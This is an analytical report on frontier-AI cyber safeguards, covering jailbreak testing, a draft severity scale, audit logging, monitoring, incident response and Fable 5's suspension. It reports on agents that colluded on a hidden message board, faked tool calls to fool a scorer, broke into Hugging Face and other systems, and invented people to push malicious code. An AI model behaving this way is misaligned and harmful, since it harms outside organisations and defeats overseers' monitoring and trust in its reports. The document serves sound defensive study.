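The UK AI Security Institute has also broken OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI said in 2025 that the institute had produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and that OpenAI had used the universal jailbreaks the institute found to strengthen its monitoring. In 2026, the institute developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. According to the technology news site The Decoder, the jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI provided for the test, including multi-step tasks. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking the final version.

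The institute warned against comparing its Fable 5 results with its tests of other safeguards, so these six hours can't be reliably compared with the days testers spent on Fable 5. The missing check on the final version is the bigger concern for an assessment. A fix can fail, or it can stop the reported attack but miss a close variant, so a result from before the fix is poor evidence about the product people use.

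For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI put more effort into training the model itself to resist jailbreaks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 91.5% on its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of this large improvement probably comes from the choice of prompts, since OpenAI's fixed set consists of attacks designed to work on its earlier models. To check that Astra had learned to resist more than familiar attacks, OpenAI had half the prompts written by an attacker model that it had not used in training.

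Even when safeguards hold 91.5% of the time, an attacker who keeps trying may get past them. If each new attack independently had an 8.5% chance of working, at least one in ten attempts would succeed about 59% of the time. OpenAI's jailbreak tests of the model leave out its production classifiers, which are meant to catch many of these attacks.

OpenAI accounts for retries directly in another test, where attackers adapt over several turns. The attacker gets n attempts, and the model succeeds only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. If attempts were independent, a model that resisted each one 99% of the time would score 99% with one attempt and about 37% with 100. Astra did better than its predecessors on this test. It would help if other developers reported results this way, because a curve showing how the score changes with the number of attempts is much more informative than a single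 rate.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks of the model and its safeguards together. One part of this work used an estimated 200,000 GPU-hours just to run the model being attacked. OpenAI's internal attackers could often read Astra's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, which ordinary users can't do. Known jailbreaks and systematic variations of them produced no successful exploits on ExploitBench. The search for new techniques found jailbreaks that got the model to help with exploit development, and OpenAI added protections against them.

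Four private red-teaming companies then found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked them. Under these criteria, OpenAI first checks whether a jailbreak unlocks behaviour that its policies forbid, then runs ExploitBench to measure how much skill the model loses while jailbroken. A jailbreak that gets forbidden answers but leaves the model unable to write exploits would count for less, and readers can't tell from "none found" how many of these there were.

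### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

A count of jailbreaks doesn't show how serious each one is, so Anthropic distinguishes three kinds. A minor jailbreak reaches only behaviour within or close to the safety margin, a narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks one specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is the most serious.

Software security has a shared scale for the severity of vulnerabilities, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, but AI developers had no equivalent when a reported jailbreak led to Fable 5's suspension in June 2026. Anthropic then began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Its early version, which Anthropic named the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, has four axes:

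| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | Significant help even for experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many distinct targets or tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many targets or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How little effort it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Success on the first or second try |
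| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | Months of specialist work, or a secret kept by a trusted reporter | Already public |

The rater adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: None (CJS-0), Low (CJS-1), Medium (CJS-2), High (CJS-3) or Critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If capability gain is zero, the rater assigns CJS-0 without scoring the other axes.

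A rater can raise the calculated level but can't lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: an output so dangerous that it needs a response on its own, a weakness that the developer can't fix soon, or other unfixed jailbreaks that increase the total risk when combined with this one.

Anthropic illustrates the scoring with Log4Shell. A jailbreak that found this flaw in December 2021, before other tools could, would score above zero on capability gain, so the rater would go on to the other axes. If the technique worked only on Log4Shell, it would score zero on breadth. The total might then understate the danger, but the rater could raise the level, because Anthropic's examples of sufficiently dangerous output include a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software.

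The same output today provides zero capability gain and the jailbreak gets CJS-0, even though the safeguard has failed in the same way. A severity score therefore needs a date, and a falling score is not evidence that the safeguards have improved.

### Problems with severity scores written by developers

Anthropic calls the scale an early draft and accepts that any scoring method will be imperfect. The most obvious problem is that developers would rate their own products' failures. A low score makes it easier to keep a model on sale and put off an expensive fix. The floor offers limited protection against this because it applies only after somebody has chosen the four scores. A developer that wanted a lower level could judge the capability gain to be smaller.

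The June report described how Amazon researchers got Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. In response, Anthropic showed that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, also found these flaws, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same demonstration. This is good evidence that the reported outputs gave attackers little new help. It is weaker evidence about the technique, which might have unlocked more on harder targets. A fair rating would require testing the technique on the hardest tasks the model can do without safeguards.

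Five of those eight models were Anthropic's own. Including them makes sense because attackers can use them too, but it means that each new release can lower the scores of later jailbreaks. If each model a company releases helps attackers somewhat more than the last, every jailbreak could be rated as a small gain while the total danger grows considerably.

Another problem with adding the axes together is that a low score on one can offset a high score on another. A technique that takes months of specialist work to find gets zero for discoverability, which is reasonable for predicting how many people will use it. However, a state's hackers could spend those months and would have good reason to keep the result secret. Discoverability also makes no difference for an attacker who already has the technique.

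A developer that reports only on the top severity level can also leave out serious findings. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1, Fable 5 or Opus 5. This is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out several jailbreaks rated High. An assessment should give the number of findings at every level and the four scores behind each rating.

OpenAI's use of ExploitBench relies less on judgement, because a program checks whether each exploit works and another tester could repeat the measurement. ExploitBench can't measure how easily a technique would spread, so it would work better for scoring part of the CJS scale than for replacing it. For the axes that still depend on judgement, developers could give the same jailbreaks to several independent raters and publish how often they agree. OpenAI is also working with industry partners on a common rating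 system, and it would be sensible to run a trial like this before governments or companies base decisions on the scores.

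## Audit logs, data retention and monitoring

An attacker can split an attack into requests that are each permitted, as in Trajectory Labs' tests of Fable 5.1. To detect this, a developer has to keep some record of requests so that it can compare those made at different times. An audit log is a protected record of requests, safeguard decisions and actions that investigators can examine later.

An audit log has to let someone establish what happened in a particular session, even if whoever caused it objects, so nobody should be able to change the log unnoticed. Developers can freely average or delete the ordinary usage data they also keep, such as token counts for billing and click counts for improving the product.

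Live monitoring checks activity as it happens and can stop it, as Fable's classifiers do. Offline monitoring searches stored records afterwards, so it can't prevent the first harmful answer, but it can compare weeks of sessions from many accounts.

### What a useful record contains

| Item | What an investigator uses it for |
|---|---|
| Time, in one time zone | Putting events in order and matching them with other companies' records |
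| Account and organisation | Connecting sessions that belong together |
| Model and classifier versions | Repeating the request on the same system |
| Safeguard score and threshold | Telling a near miss from a request that looked harmless |
| Action taken | Finding out whether the user got an answer, a refusal or a weaker model |
| Tool calls and their results | Seeing what an agent did, as well as what it wrote |
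| Reviewer's decision and reason | Counting false alarms and checking the reviewers |

Jungco, in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Took 19 Unauthorised Actions During UK Cyber Tests*, also recommends that companies running AI agents record identity changes. Otherwise, an agent that obtains someone else's password may appear in the log as that person.

If a developer logs only flagged sessions to save space, investigators cannot find the attacks that the classifiers missed, which are the ones they most need to see. Classifier scores take up very little space, so the developer can keep them for all traffic even if it deletes the text.

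### Making a deleted entry visible

Suppose a customer's agent tests a login page and triggers a safeguard, and the developer's system writes four log entries. The system computes a code for each entry by running its contents and the previous entry's code through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code and gives a completely different code if a single letter changes. The codes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

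| Entry | Time | Event | Previous code | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:07 | Account 4471 asks model 5.1 to test a login page; the model runs a scanning tool | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:02:31 | Probe 8 gives a score of 0.71, above its threshold of 0.60, and passes the exchange on | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | 14:02:32 | Classifier 3 raises the score to 0.88; the system blocks the answer, and a weaker model replies with a notice | a94b | d20f |
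| 4 | 09:15 next day | Reviewer 12 marks the flag as a false alarm and leaves the account open | d20f | 35b8 |

If someone deletes entry 3, entry 4 still contains the code d20f, but the entry now before it has the code a94b. The mismatch shows that something is missing. Changing the score in entry 3 would also change its code, which would then no longer match the one in entry 4.

A person who controls the whole log could still delete entry 3 and recalculate every later code. They could also remove entry 4, the last one, without breaking any link. If the developer regularly sends the latest code and the number of entries to a separate organisation, that organisation can detect either change by checking them against the log. The codes cannot reveal events that the system never recorded.

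Deleting a customer's prompt from a log of linked entries would break the chain. The usual solution is to store the prompt separately and put only its hash in the log, so that the developer can delete the prompt on schedule after 30 days without breaking the chain. Someone could still guess a short prompt and check whether its hash matches, so the system should add a random number to each prompt before hashing it and delete that number along with the prompt.

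### Patterns across a whole account

In an Anthropic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined the records of 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of attack techniques, producing 13,873 observations. They then scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding points for the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact.

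The number of techniques an account used was only weakly correlated with its risk score (0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The GTG-1002 espionage campaign scored the maximum of 100 with 30 techniques, but dozens of medium-risk accounts used a comparable number, and several low-risk accounts used more. GTG-1002 stood out because its operators had built software around Claude Code that let the model link the stages of an attack and carry them out by itself. A single request from the middle of that operation might have looked like a penetration tester's, but the whole sequence would have been much harder to explain as legitimate work.

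The technique most closely linked to high risk was lateral movement, which means moving from one machine to another inside a network. Only 54 accounts used Claude for it, and their average risk score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. Some of that difference may come from the scoring method, because Anthropic gives lateral movement one of the highest weights.

The share of accounts with medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed.

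The study makes a good case for monitoring whole accounts, but it can't show how well this would work in practice, because every account in it belonged to someone Anthropic had already caught. Penetration testers also move between machines and chain steps together, so the monitoring could flag them too. Anthropic could estimate the false alarms by running the same analysis on the professionals in its Cyber Verification Program.

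Anthropic also monitors how its models behave when its own staff use them, and reports in its September system card that this monitoring caught rare cases of unwanted behaviour by Mythos 5.1. Cases from real work are valuable because test designers might never have thought of them. But "rare" is hard to interpret without knowing how many sessions Anthropic monitored and what share of bad behaviour the monitor detects.

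It also matters how much of a model's use is monitored. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the company afterwards extended offline monitoring to most other internal use of its frontier agents. Before that, a lack of reported problems from those uses was weak evidence that nothing had gone wrong.

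### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In two other incidents in July 2026, one at OpenAI and one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), agents attacked real systems during cyber testing. In both, the testers had switched off the cyber classifiers that normally protect the released products, so the incidents are weak evidence about those classifiers, though they are unusually good evidence about monitoring.

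OpenAI was testing an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol on ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities. Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages and looking for ways to cheat. Between July 11 and 13, they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

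OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes three alerts:

| Date | What responders found | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Agents were scanning the research network and using an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to stop |
| July 5 | After an internal service crashed, there were signs that agents had gained administrator control of it | Took the service offline, revoked credentials, made repairs and resumed cyber evaluations on July 7 |
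| July 19 | There was unusual activity involving roles in the same internal service | Stopped the evaluation and, the next day, found the connection with Hugging Face |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) drew attention to the first alert, which came two weeks before the break-in. The monitoring tool had worked, and responders had correctly traced the activity to ExploitGym, but OpenAI misjudged what it meant. OpenAI acknowledges that even after the July alert, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not understand the significance of the message board.

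A known source can make an alert seem less urgent. Scanning that would probably have caused alarm if it came from an unknown intruder could look like the test working as planned when it came from an agent in a hacking test. Responders needed a written list of what the agents were allowed to do, so that they could check whether the activity was permitted as well as where it came from.

After Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion, OpenAI contacted it on July 17, but only as a customer asking whether its data was affected. The two companies linked the intrusion to OpenAI on July 20 by comparing records. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI found among the agents' files, and OpenAI's server name appeared in Hugging Face's investigation. Hugging Face could contribute because it had kept logs detailed enough to reconstruct more than 17,000 events, according to Axios'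 *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

OpenAI has since extended automated monitoring of its models' written reasoning and actions to training and evaluation runs for frontier models. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity surfaces, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This is probably the most important change, because an unresolved alert should now lead to a pause, whereas in June the run continued.

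According to OpenAI, the new monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating. However, OpenAI made this estimate after studying the incident closely and using hindsight to improve its searches. A fairer test would use staged incidents that the people who built the monitor had never seen.

### The AISI incident

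AISI ran a cyber challenge 122 times across seven models, deliberately giving the agents internet access. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations, in 10 of those runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to persuade its maintainer to accept the code. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

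The activity began on July 25. On the morning of July 28, AISI's general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff started reading the agent's record within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They then searched the records of all 122 runs with automated scans and expert reading, and found the other cases.

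AISI's response was much faster than OpenAI's, which took 22 days from the first alert to stopping the evaluation for good. But AISI was partly lucky, because the alert was about an unusual network route and no system was watching the runs for deception or attacks on outsiders. If the agent had used an ordinary connection, it might have continued for longer.

AISI is introducing monitoring that can flag or block such actions during a run, and it is checking past evaluations for behaviour it may have missed. Ollie Whitehouse, the technology chief of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, warned about the incident that relying on detection after the fact "will not be enough" (quoted in Muncaster, 2026, *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*). *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November, also combines monitoring with restricted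 permissions and shutdown procedures that operators have tested.

### Testing whether the log is complete

OpenAI allowed two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, to spend six days on its premises examining records of the Hugging Face attack. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes about 1,300 agent transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 had joined the attack.

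To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their dataset had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Most transcripts had small gaps, so the investigators estimated that they had a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the investigators reconstructed them and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

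In at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, agents faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. In one transcript, the recorded command was to print "REAL" and then wait, but the recorded result was "SPOOFTEST", with no wait. The agents were trying to fool the automated scorer, and every fake the investigators found was a small, obvious test. Wijk and colleagues saw no successful attempt to edit a transcript afterwards, but they couldn't rule it out.

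Linking the entries with hashes wouldn't have prevented this, because it would have preserved a false result. A better defence is to keep two records of every tool call, one from the model's side and one from the machine that runs the command, and compare them. The agent must not be able to reach either record. This is a realistic concern, since by July 19 OpenAI's agents had read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for sensors belonging to the company's security monitoring tool.

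Before release, a developer can run a simpler version of the investigators' tracing test by sending marked requests through the product and asking someone else to find each one in the log. If the developer sends 1,000 requests and all of them are in the log, the true loss rate is probably below 0.3%. The test should include blocked answers, fallbacks, crashed sessions and every cloud platform that sells the model, since gaps are most likely in unusual cases. If the 1,000 requests are split evenly across ten cases and all are found, the developer can conclude only that the loss rate in any one case is probably below 3%.

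The developer also needs to know whether anyone can make sense of the log. Many of the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack were millions of tokens long, so Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol agents do much of the reading, using about $400,000 in API credits. The agents missed a large amount of data when preparing one chart and, in another case, invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. An assessor could stage an attack, give investigators only the log, and measure how long they take to reconstruct what happened and how much they get wrong.

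### Thirty days of customers' data

Before June 2026, some business customers had agreements under which Anthropic kept none of their prompts or answers. With Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic began keeping business customers' data for 30 days. *Behold Mythos!* reported that Anthropic did this to improve its handling of malicious activity and not to train models. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* pointed out that the rule overrode existing agreements and had no opt-out.

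Anthropic introduced the retention rule to help it detect attacks spread over several sessions and accounts. If it discarded each exchange after checking it, it would have no earlier exchanges to compare with new ones. Stored data can also reveal a stolen customer login, because the account's usage changes.

The privacy and security risks of storing prompts fall mostly on people who have done nothing wrong. If prompts are kept for 30 days, a company that sends 10,000 a day would have about 300,000 in storage at any time, and they might contain source code, medical records or legal advice. Banks and hospitals often have to follow rules about who may see such material. A large store of it is also attractive to thieves.

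Anthropic expected the rule to be unpopular. In August, it wrote that the rule could pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), published the following week, acknowledges the same problem but keeps the promise not to retain eligible customers' data. OpenAI's proposed solution, Private Safety Processing, would look for patterns and send the company a narrow warning signal without the text.

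Anthropic changed its data retention policy in September. Its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system, designed with more than 100 customers, in which automated monitoring continues but the customer can hold the stored data. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, presented this as a retreat after pressure from businesses, but the retreat was only partial. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still sets a default minimum of 30 days' retention for every Fable and Mythos model. Eligible customers can use the Fable models with no retention until the new system is ready, but the page doesn't offer that exception for Mythos.

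| | Anthropic's default | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | Private Safety Processing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who holds the text** | Anthropic, for at least 30 days | The customer, in its own cloud account, if it chooses | The customer, or OpenAI with the customer's encryption keys |
| **Who learns of a suspicious pattern** | Anthropic | The customer, whose own staff can review it | OpenAI, through a signal without the text |

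Warning the customer works well when an outsider has stolen its login, because the customer wants to stop the thief, but it works badly when the attacker is the customer or the employee who receives the warning. Anthropic's real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply, but the developer should have a way to act on a serious pattern of suspicious activity that the customer ignores. An assessor should also ask whether the system can link the parts of an attack spread across several customers when each customer holds its own records.

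Customers using the temporary exception have less protection against slow attacks because there is no stored text to search later, though the classifiers still check their requests. Anthropic could show how much this matters by publishing the share of Fable's traffic that falls under the exception.

Thirty days is also a short time for some investigations. It would have been enough for AISI, which discovered its incident after three days. But OpenAI connected its agents to Hugging Face on July 20, and the agents had posted the first message on their improvised board 69 days earlier, on May 12. If OpenAI had deleted its research records after 30 days, it would have lost the records of how the problem began. Companies can keep their own research records for longer without the same harm to customers. For customers' data, a reasonable compromise is to delete the text after 30 days but keep scores,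 decisions and account-level summaries for longer, with tight limits on who may read them. The log should also record every search of it, so that the company can identify employees who look through it out of curiosity.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems, such as many of those used in hiring or credit scoring, to record events automatically. Companies that provide or use these systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Being good at hacking does not by itself make a general-purpose model high-risk under the Act. The Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test for serious risks and to document and report serious incidents, but it sets no fixed period for keeping users' prompts. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, also requires incident reports but sets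 no such period.

The GDPR, Europe's data protection law, requires companies to keep personal data no longer than its purpose demands, so a developer needs a specific reason for the retention period it chooses. The chance that the data might be useful one day is unlikely to be enough. Anthropic's 30-day period is company policy and doesn't relieve customers of their own duties. A bank that builds a high-risk credit-scoring system on Fable would have to keep its own logs for the full six months, because Anthropic would normally have deleted the prompts well before then.

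## Incident response after a safeguard fails

Logs help investigators find out what happened, but someone also has to receive the first report of a failed safeguard, judge how serious it is and act on it, sometimes within hours. Incident response covers this work until the developer has repaired the safeguard and restored the service. A developer can't arrange this during an emergency, so an assessor should check before release that the arrangements exist and work.

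### What has to exist before release

| Part of the plan | What the developer needs | How to test it in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting channel | An address that researchers, partners and users can easily find, with staff reading it at all hours | Send an unannounced report at 3 a.m. on a holiday and time the first reply from a person |
| Grading | A written severity scale, and software ready to rerun a reported technique on this model and on weaker ones | Give the staff on duty ten old jailbreaks and compare their grades with those of experts |
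| Authority | A named person, with deputies, who may tighten a safeguard or withdraw the model without further approval | Run an exercise in which nobody can reach the first person on the list |
| Technical changes | A practised way to change a classifier, undo the change, or switch the model off | Make each change on a copy of the product and time it |
| Notification list | Contacts at government offices, cloud platforms, major customers and other developers | Call every contact, and check that each has a safe way to receive a working jailbreak |

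Anthropic strengthened its reporting channels after Fable 5's suspension. On June 30, 2026, it announced a programme on HackerOne, a platform through which security researchers report flaws to companies, and a new team to watch its main jailbreak channels around the clock. It also promised to start preliminary countermeasures against the most severe jailbreaks as soon as it confirmed their severity. An example would be a jailbreak that attackers were already using to cripple banks or power grids.

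Waiting for confirmation can be costly, because the attack continues in the meantime. Suppose a temporary restriction costs users C per hour, a real attack does damage of H per hour, and the restriction would stop it. If p is the probability that the report is real, the developer should act before confirming it whenever

p × H > C

If the damage would be 50 times as great as the harm from restricting the model, it makes sense to restrict it before the investigation is finished whenever the probability of that damage is above 2%. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a developer should prepare less disruptive restrictions as well as a complete shutdown. The developer could lower the threshold at which its classifier blocks requests, or send everything related to cybersecurity to a weaker model for a day. Neither step requires training a new classifier, so staff could take either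 one while others were still examining the report.

An assessor can test the whole plan with one drill, by giving an outsider a technique that gets past the safeguards on a test copy of the product and asking them to report it. The assessor then records when a person first replies, when the report gets a severity grade, when the team makes the first protective change, and when the technique stops working on the last platform. The last two times can differ because developers often sell a model through several cloud companies as well as their own apps. The drill should also include a false or exaggerated report, because a team could achieve fast times by shutting the model down after every report, whether or not the report justified it.

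### The suspension and return of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said Anthropic had notified the US government of the release several times and the government had not objected. On the day of the release, Xander Davies, who leads red-teaming at the UK AI Security Institute, wrote on X that his team had made "substantial progress" toward a universal jailbreak. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the post but could not establish whether it influenced the US government.

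Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, was also testing the model. Its researchers found a way past one of the safeguards, and Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. By Friday morning, at least five other companies had called senior officials too, according to Axios.

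Anthropic and the government disagree about how much warning the company got. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. on Friday, June 12, gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave the reason only as a "national security threat". An official said the administration had already spent hours that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the latest model. According to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused.

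At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received an export control directive from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies it as an "Is-Informed Letter", which the department uses to tell a particular company that it needs a licence. Anthropic had to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to its Fable or Mythos models, including its own employees and people living in the United States. Under US rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as a "deemed export".

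Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone. By about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived, both models were offline. Anthropic's other models stayed available. Although the directive was about foreigners, Americans also lost access, including the defenders who were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in critical software.

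Lawyers doubted that the government had the authority to issue this order. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that export control experts had told Reuters the rules don't cover remote access, which is how most people use these models. Anthropic complied anyway. A developer facing criminal penalties is unlikely to keep a model running while courts consider the question, so its response plan has to work even when it thinks an order is wrong.

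Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday, the talks had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan. On June 26, the government let a set of US organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own apps and API on July 1, after the public had been without it for more than 18 days. Anthropic promised to restore it on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

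During the suspension, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says the model may still provide information in a very small share of cases, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

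The 99% figure is good evidence that the repair worked but weak evidence about related attacks, so an assessor should also ask for tests with wordings the developer did not use in training.

The new classifier's extra false positives might be acceptable for a few weeks after a serious attack, but they are hard to justify for blocking a technique that gives attackers little help. After the model's return, Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, complained that "trigger-happy guardrails" hinder defenders. An emergency change should therefore have a review date, when the developer has to justify keeping it.

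In return for the government lifting the controls, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and to report any malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose a licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or circumstances changed, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

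### The dispute over how serious the bypass was

Moussouris, who read the Amazon researchers' paper after Anthropic shared it with her, describes their tests in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave Fable 5, Mythos and Opus open-source code with known vulnerabilities and new code in which they had planted some. Fable 5 refused to review the code but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the patches.

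Moussouris considers this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. The exploit demonstration that Anthropic acknowledges may well be one of these test scripts, since a natural way to test a patch is to try the attack it should stop. The safeguard did fail in a narrow sense, because users could reword a request and get work that Fable 5 had just refused to do, but this doesn't settle whether the failure was dangerous.

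Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the day of the suspension, described the vulnerabilities as minor and already known, and reported that other public models could find them without any bypass. Weaker models matched Fable 5's reported results in Anthropic's later tests, which supported this account. Anthropic concluded that the bypass technique had reached only the safety margin. A finding with no capability gain would get the lowest grade on the severity scale that Anthropic later drafted.

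The government was more concerned about what else might get through. Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon is serious. An administration official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos. If officials are right about Mythos, a small hole in its safeguards deserves more attention than the same hole in a weaker model's. But they would still need evidence that the hole gave access to Mythos's dangerous abilities, and no such evidence from the Amazon report has become public.

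The UK institute's partial success against the launch safeguards, described in Davies's post, better supports the government's concern. But Anthropic stated on June 12 that nobody had disclosed to it even a concerning narrow jailbreak that led to a harmful result. Both accounts can be true only if the institute's results gave attackers nothing they couldn't have got from weaker models. Anthropic said the findings it had received were either harmless or minor, and gave no help specific to Mythos.

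Many independent security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access* reports that the signatories described Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They pointed out that other models, including a Chinese one that anyone can download, could do what the jailbreak had made possible.

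More than 80 people had signed the letter by the time Reuters reported on it, but Moussouris writes that her colleagues had not yet read the paper describing Amazon's findings. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders routinely need this kind of help, but much weaker evidence about the technique itself. Moussouris's own judgement carries more weight because she had read the paper, although Anthropic chose to show it to her.

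She also predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour, and that any attempt would only make the model less useful for defence. The first prediction was too strong, since Anthropic blocked the reported technique, but the increase in false positives supports the second.

Officials may have had other reasons for acting. Sources told Semafor that the White House suspected a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the evidence for this was unclear, and that according to Anthropic the White House never raised it in their talks. Herrera and Nolan, citing *The Washington Post*, write that the National Security Agency had also been pushing for emergency export controls before Fable's release. CyberScoop reported in *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique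 threat* that Senator Mark Warner questioned whether the administration's hostility toward Anthropic had played a part. Anthropic and the Pentagon were already fighting over military use of Claude, but Sacks denied any connection.

On the public evidence, the bypass was minor and withdrawing the model was disproportionate. Anthropic's later rules are consistent with this view. Since September, it has let every Fable 5.1 user look for vulnerabilities in source code, which is most of what Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to do. Anthropic had a good case that the bypass was minor, but that did not keep the model online. A person familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access" instead of dismissing the finding as isolated. That account suits the government and may not be true. Even so, a temporary restriction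 on Friday morning would have been far less disruptive than 18 days offline, and it would have given both sides time to test the technique.

### When a developer has to report an incident

The Fable 5 bypass probably would not have required a report under the main incident laws, because these mostly apply after serious harm. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, recognises four kinds of "critical safety incident":

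- Someone accesses, changes or steals a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count.

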